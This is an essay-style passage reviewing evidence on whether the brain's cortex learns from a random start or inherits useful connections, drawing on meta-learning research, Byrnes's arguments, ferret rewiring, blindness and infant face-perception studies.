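In all of these experiments, people wrote the learning rule, or at least the method that trained the networks. The meta-learning comparison is strongest if evolution found learning rules that people have not yet thought of. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved networks that can learn, argues that human genes evolved as recipes for learning many general skills rather than particular tasks. Experiments so far have partly answered whether an outer loop can produce such a recipe from scratch.

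An outer loop can produce a learning process that works differently from its own. In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and decisions, learns to learn in this way. In their account, dopamine, a chemical that signals unexpected rewards, slowly changes the region's connections. After practice on many related problems, the region's activity can solve a new one without further changes to those connections, as in the recurrent networks described earlier. Their simulated network kept learning after they froze its weights, and it reproduced behaviour and brain activity from several animal experiments.

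This match with the animal data makes the proposal plausible, but other models might fit the same data. In this proposal, the outer loop runs within an animal's own life. Evolution would then have supplied the dopamine signal and a layout with enough feedback to hold information in its activity, which are parts of L and A. Experience would have supplied the fast learning strategy, so some learning ability that looks inherited could be acquired in childhood.

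The networks of Lange and Sprekeler work in the same way, and are an example of how much experience such a loop can require. Each network trained for 30,000 lifetimes of 100 choices, or three million choices in total, to find a good strategy for choosing between two options, though a programmer could write such a strategy in a few lines.

Searches for the learning rule itself first rediscovered known rules and later found a new one. By 1990 a simulated evolution of simple networks had arrived at the delta rule, a standard method that changes each weight in proportion to the error. The search by Co-Reyes and colleagues arrived at temporal-difference learning, which its search language could already express. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a machine-discovered reinforcement-learning rule. Each agent in their system produces actions and a set of predictions with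 no preassigned meaning. A second network takes the agent's recent experience as input and sets targets for both, and the agent learns by moving towards those targets. The outer loop adjusts the second network so that agents trained by it earn more reward.

The discovered rule outperformed the best rules designed by people on the Atari games used to find it, and also did well on benchmarks not used in the search. Rules found with a wider variety of games worked better elsewhere, which fits the idea that an outer loop's generality depends on the variety of its tasks. The researchers found that the unassigned predictions captured important upcoming events, such as large rewards, better than the standard predictions did. The rule narrows the gap in sample efficiency between machines and people, but it still needs far more play than a person does.

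This result is the best evidence against Byrnes's view that outer loops will only tune algorithms designed by people. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that an outer loop for a human-like learner would be too slow to do more. People take years to build up an understanding of the world, and he expects an early human-like AI to need weeks, months or perhaps more than a year. If each result takes that long, he thinks the outer loop will collect only dozens of bits of information, enough to choose settings but not to design an algorithm.

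Running many learners at once would help only a little. If developers run 1,000 versions side by side for a month and keep the best one, their choice provides about 10 bits of information. Repeating this every month for ten years would provide about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Byrnes's conclusion follows if developers learn only which version did best at the end of each long run.

Oh and colleagues avoided that restriction by using gradients in their outer loop, which give a direction of improvement for every adjustable number. The loop computed them from short stretches of learning, so it did not have to wait for an agent to finish, and it collected far more information than a contest between complete lifetimes would. However, a rule chosen for quick progress may not suit long learning. The maze networks' worse performance at lifespans they had not trained for adds to this concern, though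 the discovered rule's success on unfamiliar games is encouraging. Testing whether a rule found on runs of hours also beats human designs on runs of months would settle the disagreement.

Byrnes could reply that people still designed most of the system. Oh and colleagues chose the agents' architecture, the use of gradient descent and the form of the rule, and the search filled in a component. But nobody had specified what the predictions would represent, and the researchers had to study them afterwards to learn what they did. The search therefore did more than tune a learning rate, though far less than design a brain's learning algorithm from scratch.

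Critics have also replied that in-context learning in models such as GPT-3 is already a counterexample, because no programmer wrote the procedure behind it. Byrnes accepts that an automated search discovered a kind of learning here, but he doubts that it is the right kind for AGI, because without further training a language model cannot keep building on what it has just worked out the way a human brain can.

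Byrnes also argues that people should design learning algorithms, because these rest on a few simple principles and take a lot of computation to run. Recognising a truck in a picture, by contrast, takes little computation but is too intricate to write by hand. He says an algorithm found inside a large network would run far more slowly than one written for the hardware, because the network must imitate operations such as sorting a list with huge numbers of multiplications. Critics answer that developers can choose networks whose operations suit their chips, and they expect the slowdown to be less than tenfold. Neither estimate is based on a measurement. The dispute is about running algorithms on computers and does not affect the claim that evolution found a good learning algorithm, since neurons and their learning rules evolved together.

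Byrnes accepts that evolution designed the brain's learning algorithm, and he explains why it produced an animal that learns rather than one that already knew what it needed. Suppose that an outer loop rewards a system for answering questions on a biology textbook that it can read during the test. The system can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing its contents, and the more it knows at the start, the weaker the pressure to learn. In his account, evolution avoided this problem because the genome was too small to store that much knowledge. A language model's weights have no comparable limit, so developers who want an outer loop to produce a fast learner may have to impose one, or change the problems so often that stored answers are useless.

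## Does the cortex learn from scratch? The anatomical evidence

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes also argues that most of the brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum (structures beneath the cortex that help select actions) and the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the head that fine-tunes movement). He expects their output to help the animal no more often than chance until they have learned something during its life. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie at the base of the brain and control functions such as hunger and breathing, work from birth.

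He estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%, and he puts the total at over 90%. He lowered this from 96% in 2024 because parts of the pallidum, which is next to the striatum, seemed to be an extension of the brainstem, and because the thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex, has other functions besides helping the cortex learn.

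A cortex that learns from scratch can still inherit a lot. Byrnes accepts that it inherits its learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its parts, and settings such as learning rates, which can differ between regions and change with age. It also receives inherited training signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would be compatible with his hypothesis. In the scheme's terms, A and L can be as elaborate as evolution could make them, but the cortex's w0 contains nothing useful. Byrnes therefore rejects the pretraining comparison for the cortex, but architecture search and meta-learning both fit. Pretraining could still describe the brainstem. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

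Learning from scratch can also produce skills we would normally call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. Another part of its brain could learn to sing by trial and error, using the brainstem's response as a reward. Every bird of the species might then sing much the same song, even though each had to learn it. A skill that all adults share is therefore weak evidence of inherited connections in the cortex.

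A brain region can change with experience without learning from scratch. Each time a mouse wins a fight, one connection in its hypothalamus grows stronger, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program. The connection stores perhaps one number, whereas a learning system may adjust millions and would probably work better if it were larger.

He says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding good explanations for facts about the brain. Other people have less reason to be convinced, because a hypothesis that allows any inherited layout and any training signal can fit many facts. The anatomical evidence is easier to check. The main alternative is that the cortex inherits useful connection strengths. Both views allow an inherited layout, so only evidence about the strengths can distinguish them.

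| Finding | What a random start would lead us to expect | What useful inherited strengths would lead us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical areas have similar circuits | Learning makes the areas different | Inherited strengths could also make them different |
| Vision reaches the auditory cortex | It learns to see about as easily as the visual cortex, apart from differences in layout | It learns to see slowly if its strengths suit only sound |
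| The visual cortex gets no signals from the eyes | Each area learns whatever its remaining inputs and training signals can teach | Each area keeps its usual function, even if nothing could teach it |
| Genes mark out cortical areas | Possible, since genes set the layout | Possible |
| Fine wiring differs between genetically identical animals | Expected | Only coarse patterns of strengths can be inherited |

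### One circuit or many

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, processes information in a similar way. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". According to *The life of the cortical column*, he supported this claim with counts by Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), who found about 110 neurons in a standard narrow cylinder of tissue almost everywhere they looked. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, where a cylinder contains about 270 neurons.

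Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts the cortex's uniformity should probably accept learning from scratch too. If one kind of circuit handles vision, language, planning and movement in the adult cortex, something must make the areas different, and learning is an obvious candidate. Engineers train networks with the same transformer architecture to produce text, images, music or robot movements.

The argument has a gap, because two areas with the same layout could inherit different connection strengths. Two copies of an artificial network trained on different tasks have the same layers and unit counts, so counting units can't distinguish them. Uniform anatomy is therefore compatible with a structured start if the genome can encode separate strengths for each area, though this would take more genetic information.

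Later research has also weakened the claim that the cortex is uniform. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* cites a study of four primate species in which neurons were unevenly distributed across the cortex, with the highest density in the primary visual cortex. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*, the branches on which some neurons receive signals become more complex from the primary visual cortex to the areas beyond it. In *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, Beul and Hilgetag (2015) note that the standard diagram of a cortical circuit came from the primary visual cortex, which is an extreme case because most areas have fewer neurons and less distinct layers. Beul and Hilgetag therefore doubt that the same wiring applies everywhere. But *Neural architectures in the light of comparative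 connectomics* notes that the many similarities between areas in recent reconstructions of mouse cortex strongly support a repeated circuit.

Byrnes treats the differences between cortical areas as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that the cortex changes gradually from regions with three layers to regions with six. If these regions ran unrelated algorithms, we would not expect a useful version at every step in between, just as no series of useful programs leads from sorting a list to solving a logic puzzle. This is a good argument that the areas are related, but it doesn't show that the settings are minor. If every difference counts as a setting, it is also hard to see what could refute uniformity. Learning from scratch does not depend on uniformity, however. Uniformity would support Byrnes's hypothesis, but he would accept thousands of different learning algorithms, so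 a lack of it would do the hypothesis little harm.

### Vision in the auditory cortex

One way to test Mountcastle's claim is to send a sensory area signals from a different sense, as Mriganka Sur's laboratory did in newborn ferrets. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, researchers destroy a structure that normally receives signals from the eyes and cut the nerve fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes visual signals to the auditory cortex. The surgery is done before fibres from the thalamus have grown into the cortex.

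*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) examined the adult ferrets. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex did the same, and were just as selective. Connections within the cortex had also changed. A dye injected at one point revealed about 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired auditory cortex and the normal visual cortex, but only 4 in a normal auditory cortex.

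The rewired cortex still differed from a normal visual cortex, where preferred angles are arranged around points like the vanes of a pinwheel. It had about 1.1 of these points per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex, and larger regions that shared one preferred angle. Sharma and colleagues took these differences to suggest that activity can reshape the cortex only within limits. However, most of the rerouted signals came from a different class of retinal cell than the one that normally supplies the visual cortex, so the input may explain part of the difference.

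A companion study tested whether the animals could use this pathway. The researchers showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired cortex served, and the ferrets responded as if they saw the lights rather than heard them. Destroying the rewired cortex greatly reduced this ability.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, interpret the result more cautiously because the primary auditory and visual areas have similar circuits. Both may do the same basic processing on whatever signals reach them, and the same surgery might not work with the prefrontal cortex. They also object that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require neurons tuned to angles. In the companion study, the ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, although less well than with normal vision. This does not show that they could use the stripes' angle.

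The experiment is good evidence that the auditory cortex does not inherit fixed connections that work only for sound. It is weaker evidence for a random start, because the auditory cortex could begin with connection strengths that suit many kinds of signal, or with strengths for sound that visual experience then overwrites. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare how much visual experience a rewired cortex and a visual cortex each need to reach the same level of skill. The ferret studies described only the final result in adults.

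Even a normal auditory cortex may respond to visual input. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports such responses in normal ferrets. Sharma and colleagues found no visual signal when they imaged the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but imaging averages over many cells and could miss a few scattered responsive cells.

### Visual cortex without sight

Blindness from birth tests the same idea without surgery. Makin and Krakauer argue that neuroscientists have been too quick to conclude that the visual cortex of blind people takes on new functions. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new input and performs a computation absent from the ordinary brain, and both affect behaviour. In their view, blindness strengthens connections and abilities that sighted people already have.

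People born blind activate their visual cortex when they read Braille, but the area may be processing language rather than touch. In one experiment, magnetic pulses that disrupted it doubled their reading errors. The pulses did more harm there than over the part of the cortex that feels the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Other pulses over the visual cortex disrupted blind people's understanding of words. The effects of such pulses also spread beyond their target, so disruption elsewhere may have contributed to the errors.

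Many higher visual areas seem to keep their usual function in blind people. One area that responds to pictures of body parts in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. In another area, different categories of sound produce activity patterns in blind people that resemble those produced by pictures of the same categories in sighted people.

Useful inherited strengths could explain this result, but so could the layout alone, as long as something in the person's experience could have taught the preserved function. The people in these studies were adults with decades of experience of hands and voices. If an area receives most of its input from regions that track the body and sends its output to regions that move the limbs, a random network in that position could learn about bodies from touch as well as from sight.

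Language and mathematics are harder to explain as preserved visual functions. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responds more to complex sentences and difficult sums than to simple ones. In one study, people with stronger responses did better on a grammar test. Several of these effects are weaker in people who lost their sight as adults. One explanation is that the cortex begins with the potential for many functions and takes on whatever its inputs provide. Makin and Krakauer reply that such complicated tasks leave many other explanations open, but Xiao and colleagues doubt that strengthening existing inputs is enough to explain responses that depend on the type and difficulty of the task.

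Responses to grammar in the visual areas of blind people are the best evidence from this group for a random start, since there would be no reason for a visual area to inherit connections for grammar. It is uncertain how much these responses matter. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the early visual areas of people born blind responded to spoken words, but researchers could extract only weak information about fine differences in meaning from the activity in these areas.

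The inputs that the visual cortex receives in blind adults may not be new. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared spontaneous brain activity in 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in the visual cortex correlates more strongly with activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the pattern is reversed. In infants, the secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults, and the primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups. These results agree with Makin and Krakauer that blindness does not have to create the links seen in blind adults. They also suggest that the pattern in sighted adults depends partly on seeing and is not simply inherited.

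Other features do appear without sight. Neighbouring points in the visual field normally correspond to neighbouring points in each early visual area. Xiao and colleagues cite studies of spontaneous activity that found much the same correspondence between areas in people born blind and in people born without eyes. In the latter, neither vision nor spontaneous retinal activity could have produced it. This is strong evidence for an inherited layout, which Byrnes's hypothesis allows.

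The most direct challenge to a random start comes from children who had cataracts removed as late as age 12. According to Makin and Krakauer, they could see some things right after surgery and experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because they lie across converging rails. If the illusion depends on assumptions about perspective, these children seem to have had some of those assumptions before they had ever seen clearly. But cataracts may let some light through. Makin and Krakauer respond by citing a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity. That study provides little evidence about the cortex, because fish do much of their seeing with the tectum, whose mammalian counterpart is in the brainstem, where Byrnes also expects inherited circuits.

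### Genes, thalamic fibres and modules

The visual cortex is at the back of the head in nearly everyone, so something must determine its position. The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988 that the layer of cells that produces cortical neurons already contains a map of the future areas, which he called a protomap. A year later Dennis O'Leary proposed that the early cortex is a more uniform "protocortex", whose areas come to differ largely because they receive different fibres from the thalamus. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes a wider disagreement, nearly a century old, between researchers who see the cortex as a set of specialised areas and those who see it as a more general network.

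Each side has experimental support. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a source of FGF8, a signalling protein, at the back of the developing cortex in mouse embryos. The mice grew a partial second copy of the area that receives signals from the whiskers, which shows that a chemical signal inside the cortex can determine where an area forms. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and O'Leary had moved tissue from the future visual cortex of rat embryos into the whisker area of newborn rats. The tissue developed the whisker area's characteristic clusters of cells, so the arriving fibres can also shape an area. The two results are compatible if genes in the cortex set rough boundaries and help guide fibres to their targets, and the fibres then determine much of the detail.

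This debate has limited bearing on Byrnes's view, because both explanations concern which fibres arrive where and what kinds of cell grow there, and he accepts that all of this can be inherited. Neither experiment measured whether the connections inside an area start out with useful strengths.

The fibres from the thalamus could still carry a lot of inherited structure into a cortex with random connection strengths. If fibres that represent a row of neighbouring points in the visual field all end on one neuron, the neuron will respond to an edge along that row, whatever the strengths of its connections to other cortical neurons. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar explanation of neurons' tuning to angles, in which the arriving fibres provide a slight bias that connections within the cortex amplify. Such a response would not by itself refute Byrnes, because his definition concerns output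 that helps the animal. Other parts of the brain might still have to learn what the response means, much as untrained artificial networks can contain useful information without producing useful output. But the more organised the input, the less a network has to learn, and the more of its efficiency we should credit to inherited layout.

Supporters of evolved modularity, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, make the stronger claim that natural selection built specialised mechanisms into the mind for particular problems. Byrnes expects most of them to reject his hypothesis. Strokes around the time of birth provide some support for specialisation. If all parts of the cortex could learn anything equally well, a function lost to such a stroke should be able to move almost anywhere in the cortex. But according to Makin and Krakauer, most infants who have these strokes develop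 lifelong disabilities. When language does recover after damage to the left side of the brain, it usually relies on the matching areas on the right, which already respond to language in most people. Byrnes emphasises the infants who recover completely, and concludes that some of the cortex's inherited complexity isn't necessary for human intelligence.

These cases show that position in the cortex matters, which both sides can explain. The right-hemisphere areas that correspond to the language areas have similar connections to hearing and speech, so they would be well placed to learn language even if their connection strengths began at random. To support the claim that a module has inherited knowledge, researchers would need to find the area performing its special function before the relevant experience, or after too little of it to learn from.

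### Random wiring

Byrnes's most specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Suppose five situations all activate the same 30 incoming fibres, with only slight differences in strength. After thousands of granule cells have each combined a few of those fibres, the five situations may activate quite different sets of cells. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation. It makes learning easier for the next layer, because changing the response to one situation no longer disturbs the responses to the others.

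Byrnes thinks that the exact combinations are random. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Recording one bit about the wiring of each would take 50 billion bits, nearly eight times what the genome can hold. A short rule could generate a regular pattern instead, but a random mixture works well. In fruit flies, genetically identical individuals have different wiring in the equivalent cells. If it isn't fixed in advance which cell will carry which combination, evolution cannot set useful strengths on the connections leading out of the cells, so the next layer has to learn them.

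Of all the anatomical evidence, random wiring best distinguishes a random start from a structured one, because it concerns the connection strengths themselves. It would also explain why selection never gave these circuits a head start, even if one would have been useful. But Byrnes claims randomness only on a small scale, which rules out fine-grained inherited strengths but not coarse ones. If a patch of granule cells mixes signals only from the left hand, a genome could still specify strong connections from the whole patch to neurons that control that hand. The spiking networks of Stöckl and colleagues worked without learning even though their genome set only connection probabilities.

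The argument is also weaker for the neocortex than for the cerebellum. Byrnes lists one layer in many neocortical areas as a site of pattern separation, but some areas lack that layer. A commenter on his essay objected that neighbouring cells in the layer respond to similar things, and that their connections to the next layer follow patterns. Learning could have produced those patterns, but the commenter added that some neurons in the visual cortex are already tuned to angles in animals that have never opened their eyes.

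### Where the cell types are

Marblestone adds evidence from cell atlases, which sort neurons into types by the genes active in them. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he cites a 2023 mouse brain atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues in which the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem have a disproportionate number of cell types. He argues that a learning system needs only a generic scaffold, while a system that provides instincts and training signals needs special parts for each.

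The fruit fly is a smaller example. Its brain has about 20 kinds of dopamine-releasing neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Marblestone suggests that each kind could train its own part to predict something different. If so, much of what the fly inherits for learning is a set of separate training signals, the kind of contribution that the meta-learning comparison emphasises.

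The atlas supports Byrnes's division of the brain, but the number of cell types is an indirect measure of inherited knowledge. The hypothalamus controls many hormones and drives, and may need many cell types for reasons unrelated to teaching. A region with few types could also inherit detailed connection strengths through rules based on position, like those that let a small genome generate a digit-recognition network. Still, the networks of Stöckl and colleagues needed many types, so if the cortex has relatively few, it is less likely to contain elaborate circuits that work without learning.

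### When the cortex starts

Any test of a random start depends on when we say the cortex begins. The commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether it begins when its first connections form, when the brain removes surplus ones, or at birth. Growth and learning overlap, so a connection that develops before birth might count as part of the starting state or as the first thing learned. Byrnes notes that the cortex could learn in the womb from sounds, movement or spontaneous activity in the retina. If it did, it could already be useful at birth and still have learned from scratch.

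Byrnes replied by asking whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning algorithm with a random start. The commenter found it conceivable that such a program would end up working much like a brain, but expected it to take somewhat longer without the shortcuts that evolution provided.

Byrnes could accept that concession when the goal is building AI, because his forecast depends on what the program can eventually learn. But the shortcuts are part of what we want to measure if we are explaining why people need so little data. If coarse inherited connection strengths saved an infant several months of looking at the world, they would hardly change what an adult can do, but w0 would still have contributed to sample efficiency. Experiments that compare only the final abilities of different cortical areas cannot detect this contribution.

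## What brains and animals can do at birth

An inborn shortcut that saves an infant months of learning may leave no trace in the adult, so the best place to look for one is in newborns. But observers may see a skill that isn't there, or the animal may have learned a real one in the womb or in its first weeks. Byrnes expects the brainstem to inherit detailed circuits, so a newborn's skill counts against his learning-from-scratch hypothesis only if it comes from the cortex or another region that he thinks starts out random.

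### Skills without practice

Chickens and foals can walk on their first day. Human infants typically don't roll over until seven months, according to *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*. Foals must have inherited most of their balance, because they can't practise balancing in the womb, where fluid supports their weight.

Much of that inheritance probably lies outside the cortex. In 1966 Soviet researchers found that cats could still walk on a treadmill after surgery disconnected the cortex, if an electric current stimulated a spot in the midbrain. Stronger current turned the walk into a trot and then a gallop. Ten years later Lars Bjursten and colleagues described cats that had lost their cortex in infancy and still grew up able to move around, eat and groom themselves. Cats do need the cortex to place their paws precisely, such as on the rungs of a ladder. If hoofed animals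 are similar, Karpathy's newborn zebra is good evidence that evolution prepares the brainstem and spinal cord, but weak evidence about the cortex.

Some inherited skills appear well after birth. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed adult laboratory mice a dark disc that grew rapidly on a screen overhead, as a diving hawk would. The mice ran for shelter or froze, although life in a cage had given them no reason to flee from shapes above them. This inherited escape reaction, which Byrnes gives as an example, depends on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eyes.

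Burrowing is a more elaborate example. The oldfield mouse digs a long tunnel to its nest and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. Its close relative, the deer mouse, digs a short tunnel and no escape tunnel. Hopi Hoekstra's laboratory crossed the two species and traced most of the difference to a few regions of the genome, with separate regions affecting tunnel length and escape tunnels. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dug their own species' burrows, so they had not copied their parents. But the genome need not contain a plan of the burrow. A stronger urge to keep digging would make a tunnel longer, and a mouse could inherit a sense of when a burrow feels finished and learn from it as it digs. These experiments did not identify the brain region involved.

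Human newborns may not be able to imitate facial gestures, one of the most famous skills psychologists have credited to them. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths after an adult did so. To imitate these gestures, a baby would have to match the face it sees to its own, which it has never seen. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed a larger group of babies through their first nine weeks and found that they stuck out their tongues about as often after watching other gestures as after watching an adult do the same. Meltzoff and others criticised that study's methods. A later analysis of many experiments found imitation on average, but the effect's size depended on which researchers had done the work. The evidence is too uncertain to support any claim about inheritance.

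Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph (2023) argue that at birth the human cortex does not yet control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs, and that it gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. If newborns do imitate, structures below the cortex must produce the movements. They therefore doubt that an infant's glances and reaches reveal adult-like thinking. By the same argument, a newborn's clumsiness does not show that its cortex lacks useful connections, because the cortex could not yet use them to control movement. To find out whether those connections exist, researchers have to record the cortex's activity directly.

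### Newborn monkeys have maps before categories

Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques, aged 10 and 18 days, with functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood supply. Films produced almost no response in the cortex at this age, so the researchers recorded the monkeys as they slept or sat quietly in the dark. Areas whose activity rises and falls together are probably connected, so these correlations gave an outline of the wiring.

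In the newborn monkeys, the visual areas already formed the two main groups that adults have, one towards the top of the brain and one along its side and underside. The researchers then divided the primary visual cortex into eight bands, from the centre of gaze outwards, and matched each point elsewhere in the visual cortex to the band whose activity it followed most closely. More than a year later, when the same monkeys could hold their gaze steady, the researchers measured the maps directly with moving rings. The newborn estimates differed from the direct measurements by 2.2 degrees of visual angle on average, compared with 1.4 degrees for estimates made by the same resting method at three years of age, so the newborn maps were already fairly accurate.

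Ten days of sight probably did not create these maps. Arcaro and Livingstone note that nerve fibres grow 0.4 to 1.4 millimetres a day, or at most 14 millimetres in ten days, which is too little to link matching areas on opposite sides of the brain. They think chemical signals and activity in the womb build the maps together. The newborn scans covered only two animals. These maps are also mostly layout, and a cortex can inherit its layout and still learn from scratch.

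The newborns had no regions for particular kinds of object. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, researchers repeatedly scanned four infant macaques that lived with their mothers and other monkeys. Adult macaques have face patches, small areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other things. In the infants, these became clear and stable only at about 200 days of age.

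Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that the map determines where the patches form. The place where one face patch would later appear already corresponded to the centre of gaze. Parts of the map near the centre respond more strongly to fine detail and curves, and parts further out respond more strongly to coarse detail or straight lines. Monkeys look directly at faces, which are full of curves, so faces keep activating the same part of the map. Learning could then build a face patch there without an inherited picture of a face.

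Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested this idea by raising three macaques that almost never saw a face. The staff who reared them wore welders' masks but played with them several times a day. The monkeys had toys and furry surrogates, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Four normally raised macaques developed face patches, but the three deprived monkeys did not. The deprived monkeys had normal maps of the visual field, and they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes, all of which they had seen. On average, about 310 cubic millimetres of the relevant area responded more to hands than to objects in the deprived monkeys, compared with about 200 in the others.

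When a picture contained both faces and hands, the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, while the ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces. The ordinary monkeys preferred faces before they had face patches, so the patches cannot have caused the preference. Arcaro and colleagues propose that monkeys learn from daily rewards what is worth looking at, and that where they look then determines what each part of the map specialises in.

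Alternatively, the monkeys may have inherited a face region that withered from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that an inheritance that survives only with experience of faces is hard to tell from learning. The difference still matters for sample efficiency, because a region that needs only a few faces to confirm its function would learn faster than one that has to learn everything. The researchers also didn't show the deprived monkeys any faces until they were 90 days old, so the study could have missed an early preference that had already faded.

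*Face processing in animal models* cites an earlier study of deprived macaques by Yoichi Sugita as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that monkeys prefer faces even if they have never seen one. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference in Sugita's deprived monkeys was not statistically significant. With so few monkeys, that result neither establishes nor rules out an inherited preference.

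Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, argue for an inherited face detector. They cite experiments in which newborn babies and newly hatched chicks preferred faces, and their own recordings of neurons that responded selectively to faces in young chicks that had never seen a face. An inherited detector could be crude and leave the cortex to learn the rest, as in the earlier example of a training signal that rewards an infant for looking at people. Chicks and primates may also differ.

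An animal can have face-selective neurons without having inherited a template for faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on photographs after removing every picture with a face in it. The network showed no significant loss in its ability to recognise faces or tell them apart. Some of its units still responded mainly to faces, though less selectively than usual, so general visual experience had been enough to produce them. The deprived monkeys' lack of face patches also does not prove that they were bad at recognising faces.

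### What infants' brains distinguish in the first months

Infants rarely lie still in a scanner, so early studies were small. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reported that infants' brains had an adult-like arrangement of preferences for faces and scenes, but a test on six infants found no region that responded more to faces than to objects. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combined two sets of scans of infants aged two to nine months watching films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The scans produced usable data from 65 infants, but only 33 had enough for tests of particular regions. In each of those infants, the researchers used some of the data to find the points that responded most to faces and the rest to measure the response, so that random fluctuations would not be mistaken for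 a preference.

Even in the youngest group, aged two to five months, faces produced significantly stronger responses than the other categories in three regions. One was the fusiform face area, which adults use to recognise faces, and the others were parts of the temporal and frontal lobes with social functions. A fourth region, which handles parts of faces at an earlier stage of processing, did not yet show a clear preference for faces. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports face responses in scalp recordings only after four months. The results may be compatible, because the youngest group includes infants older than four months and scalp electrodes can miss activity in a small region.

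In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues left out faces to study objects that evolution was less likely to have prepared the brain for. They scanned awake infants who saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts. They analysed 101 infants of about two months, 44 of about nine months and 17 adults. For each age group, they made a table of how similar the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures, then compared the tables. A correlation of 1 between the infants' and adults' tables would mean that the infants' brains grouped the pictures exactly as the adults' did.

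| Correlation | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the adult table, early visual cortex | 0.79 | 0.79 | – |
| With the adult table, ventral visual cortex (on the brain's underside) | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |
| With the adult table, lateral visual cortex (on its side) | 0.12 | 0.30 | – |
| With a division into animals and other things, ventral visual cortex | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The last row controls for differences in the size, colour and shape of the objects. At two months the ventral visual cortex already separated categories to some extent, even though the lateral region, which handles intermediate stages of object recognition in adults, hardly distinguished between pictures. Development therefore did not proceed stage by stage from simple features to complex ones. The brain may separate animals from other things without any idea of what is alive, since at every age it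 grouped rubber ducks with the animals.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants' brains with AlexNet. At both ages, a trained network matched the infants' visual cortex better than an untrained network with the same layout. This held even when the network was trained without labels, which a two-month-old couldn't use either. The layout with random weights is therefore not enough to explain what these infants' brains do, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the infants learned the rest or inherited it.

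Two months may be long enough to learn a lot. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* estimates that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten waking hours a day, or about 216,000 objects in 60 days, although a baby that young sees fine detail and colour poorly. The category structure in the ventral visual cortex was also faint. The average correlation between one two-month-old's response to a picture and another's was below 0.01 for every pair of pictures, so the researchers could detect the structure only by combining data from many infants.

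Premature babies could help separate learning from growth. At the same age counted from the due date, a baby born six weeks early has had six more weeks of sight than a full-term baby. Its visual cortex should be ahead if experience creates the categories, and no different if growth creates them. The group scanned at two months included 29 premature infants, and O'Doherty and colleagues plan to make this comparison. Some of these infants had spent time in intensive care, which could hide an advantage.

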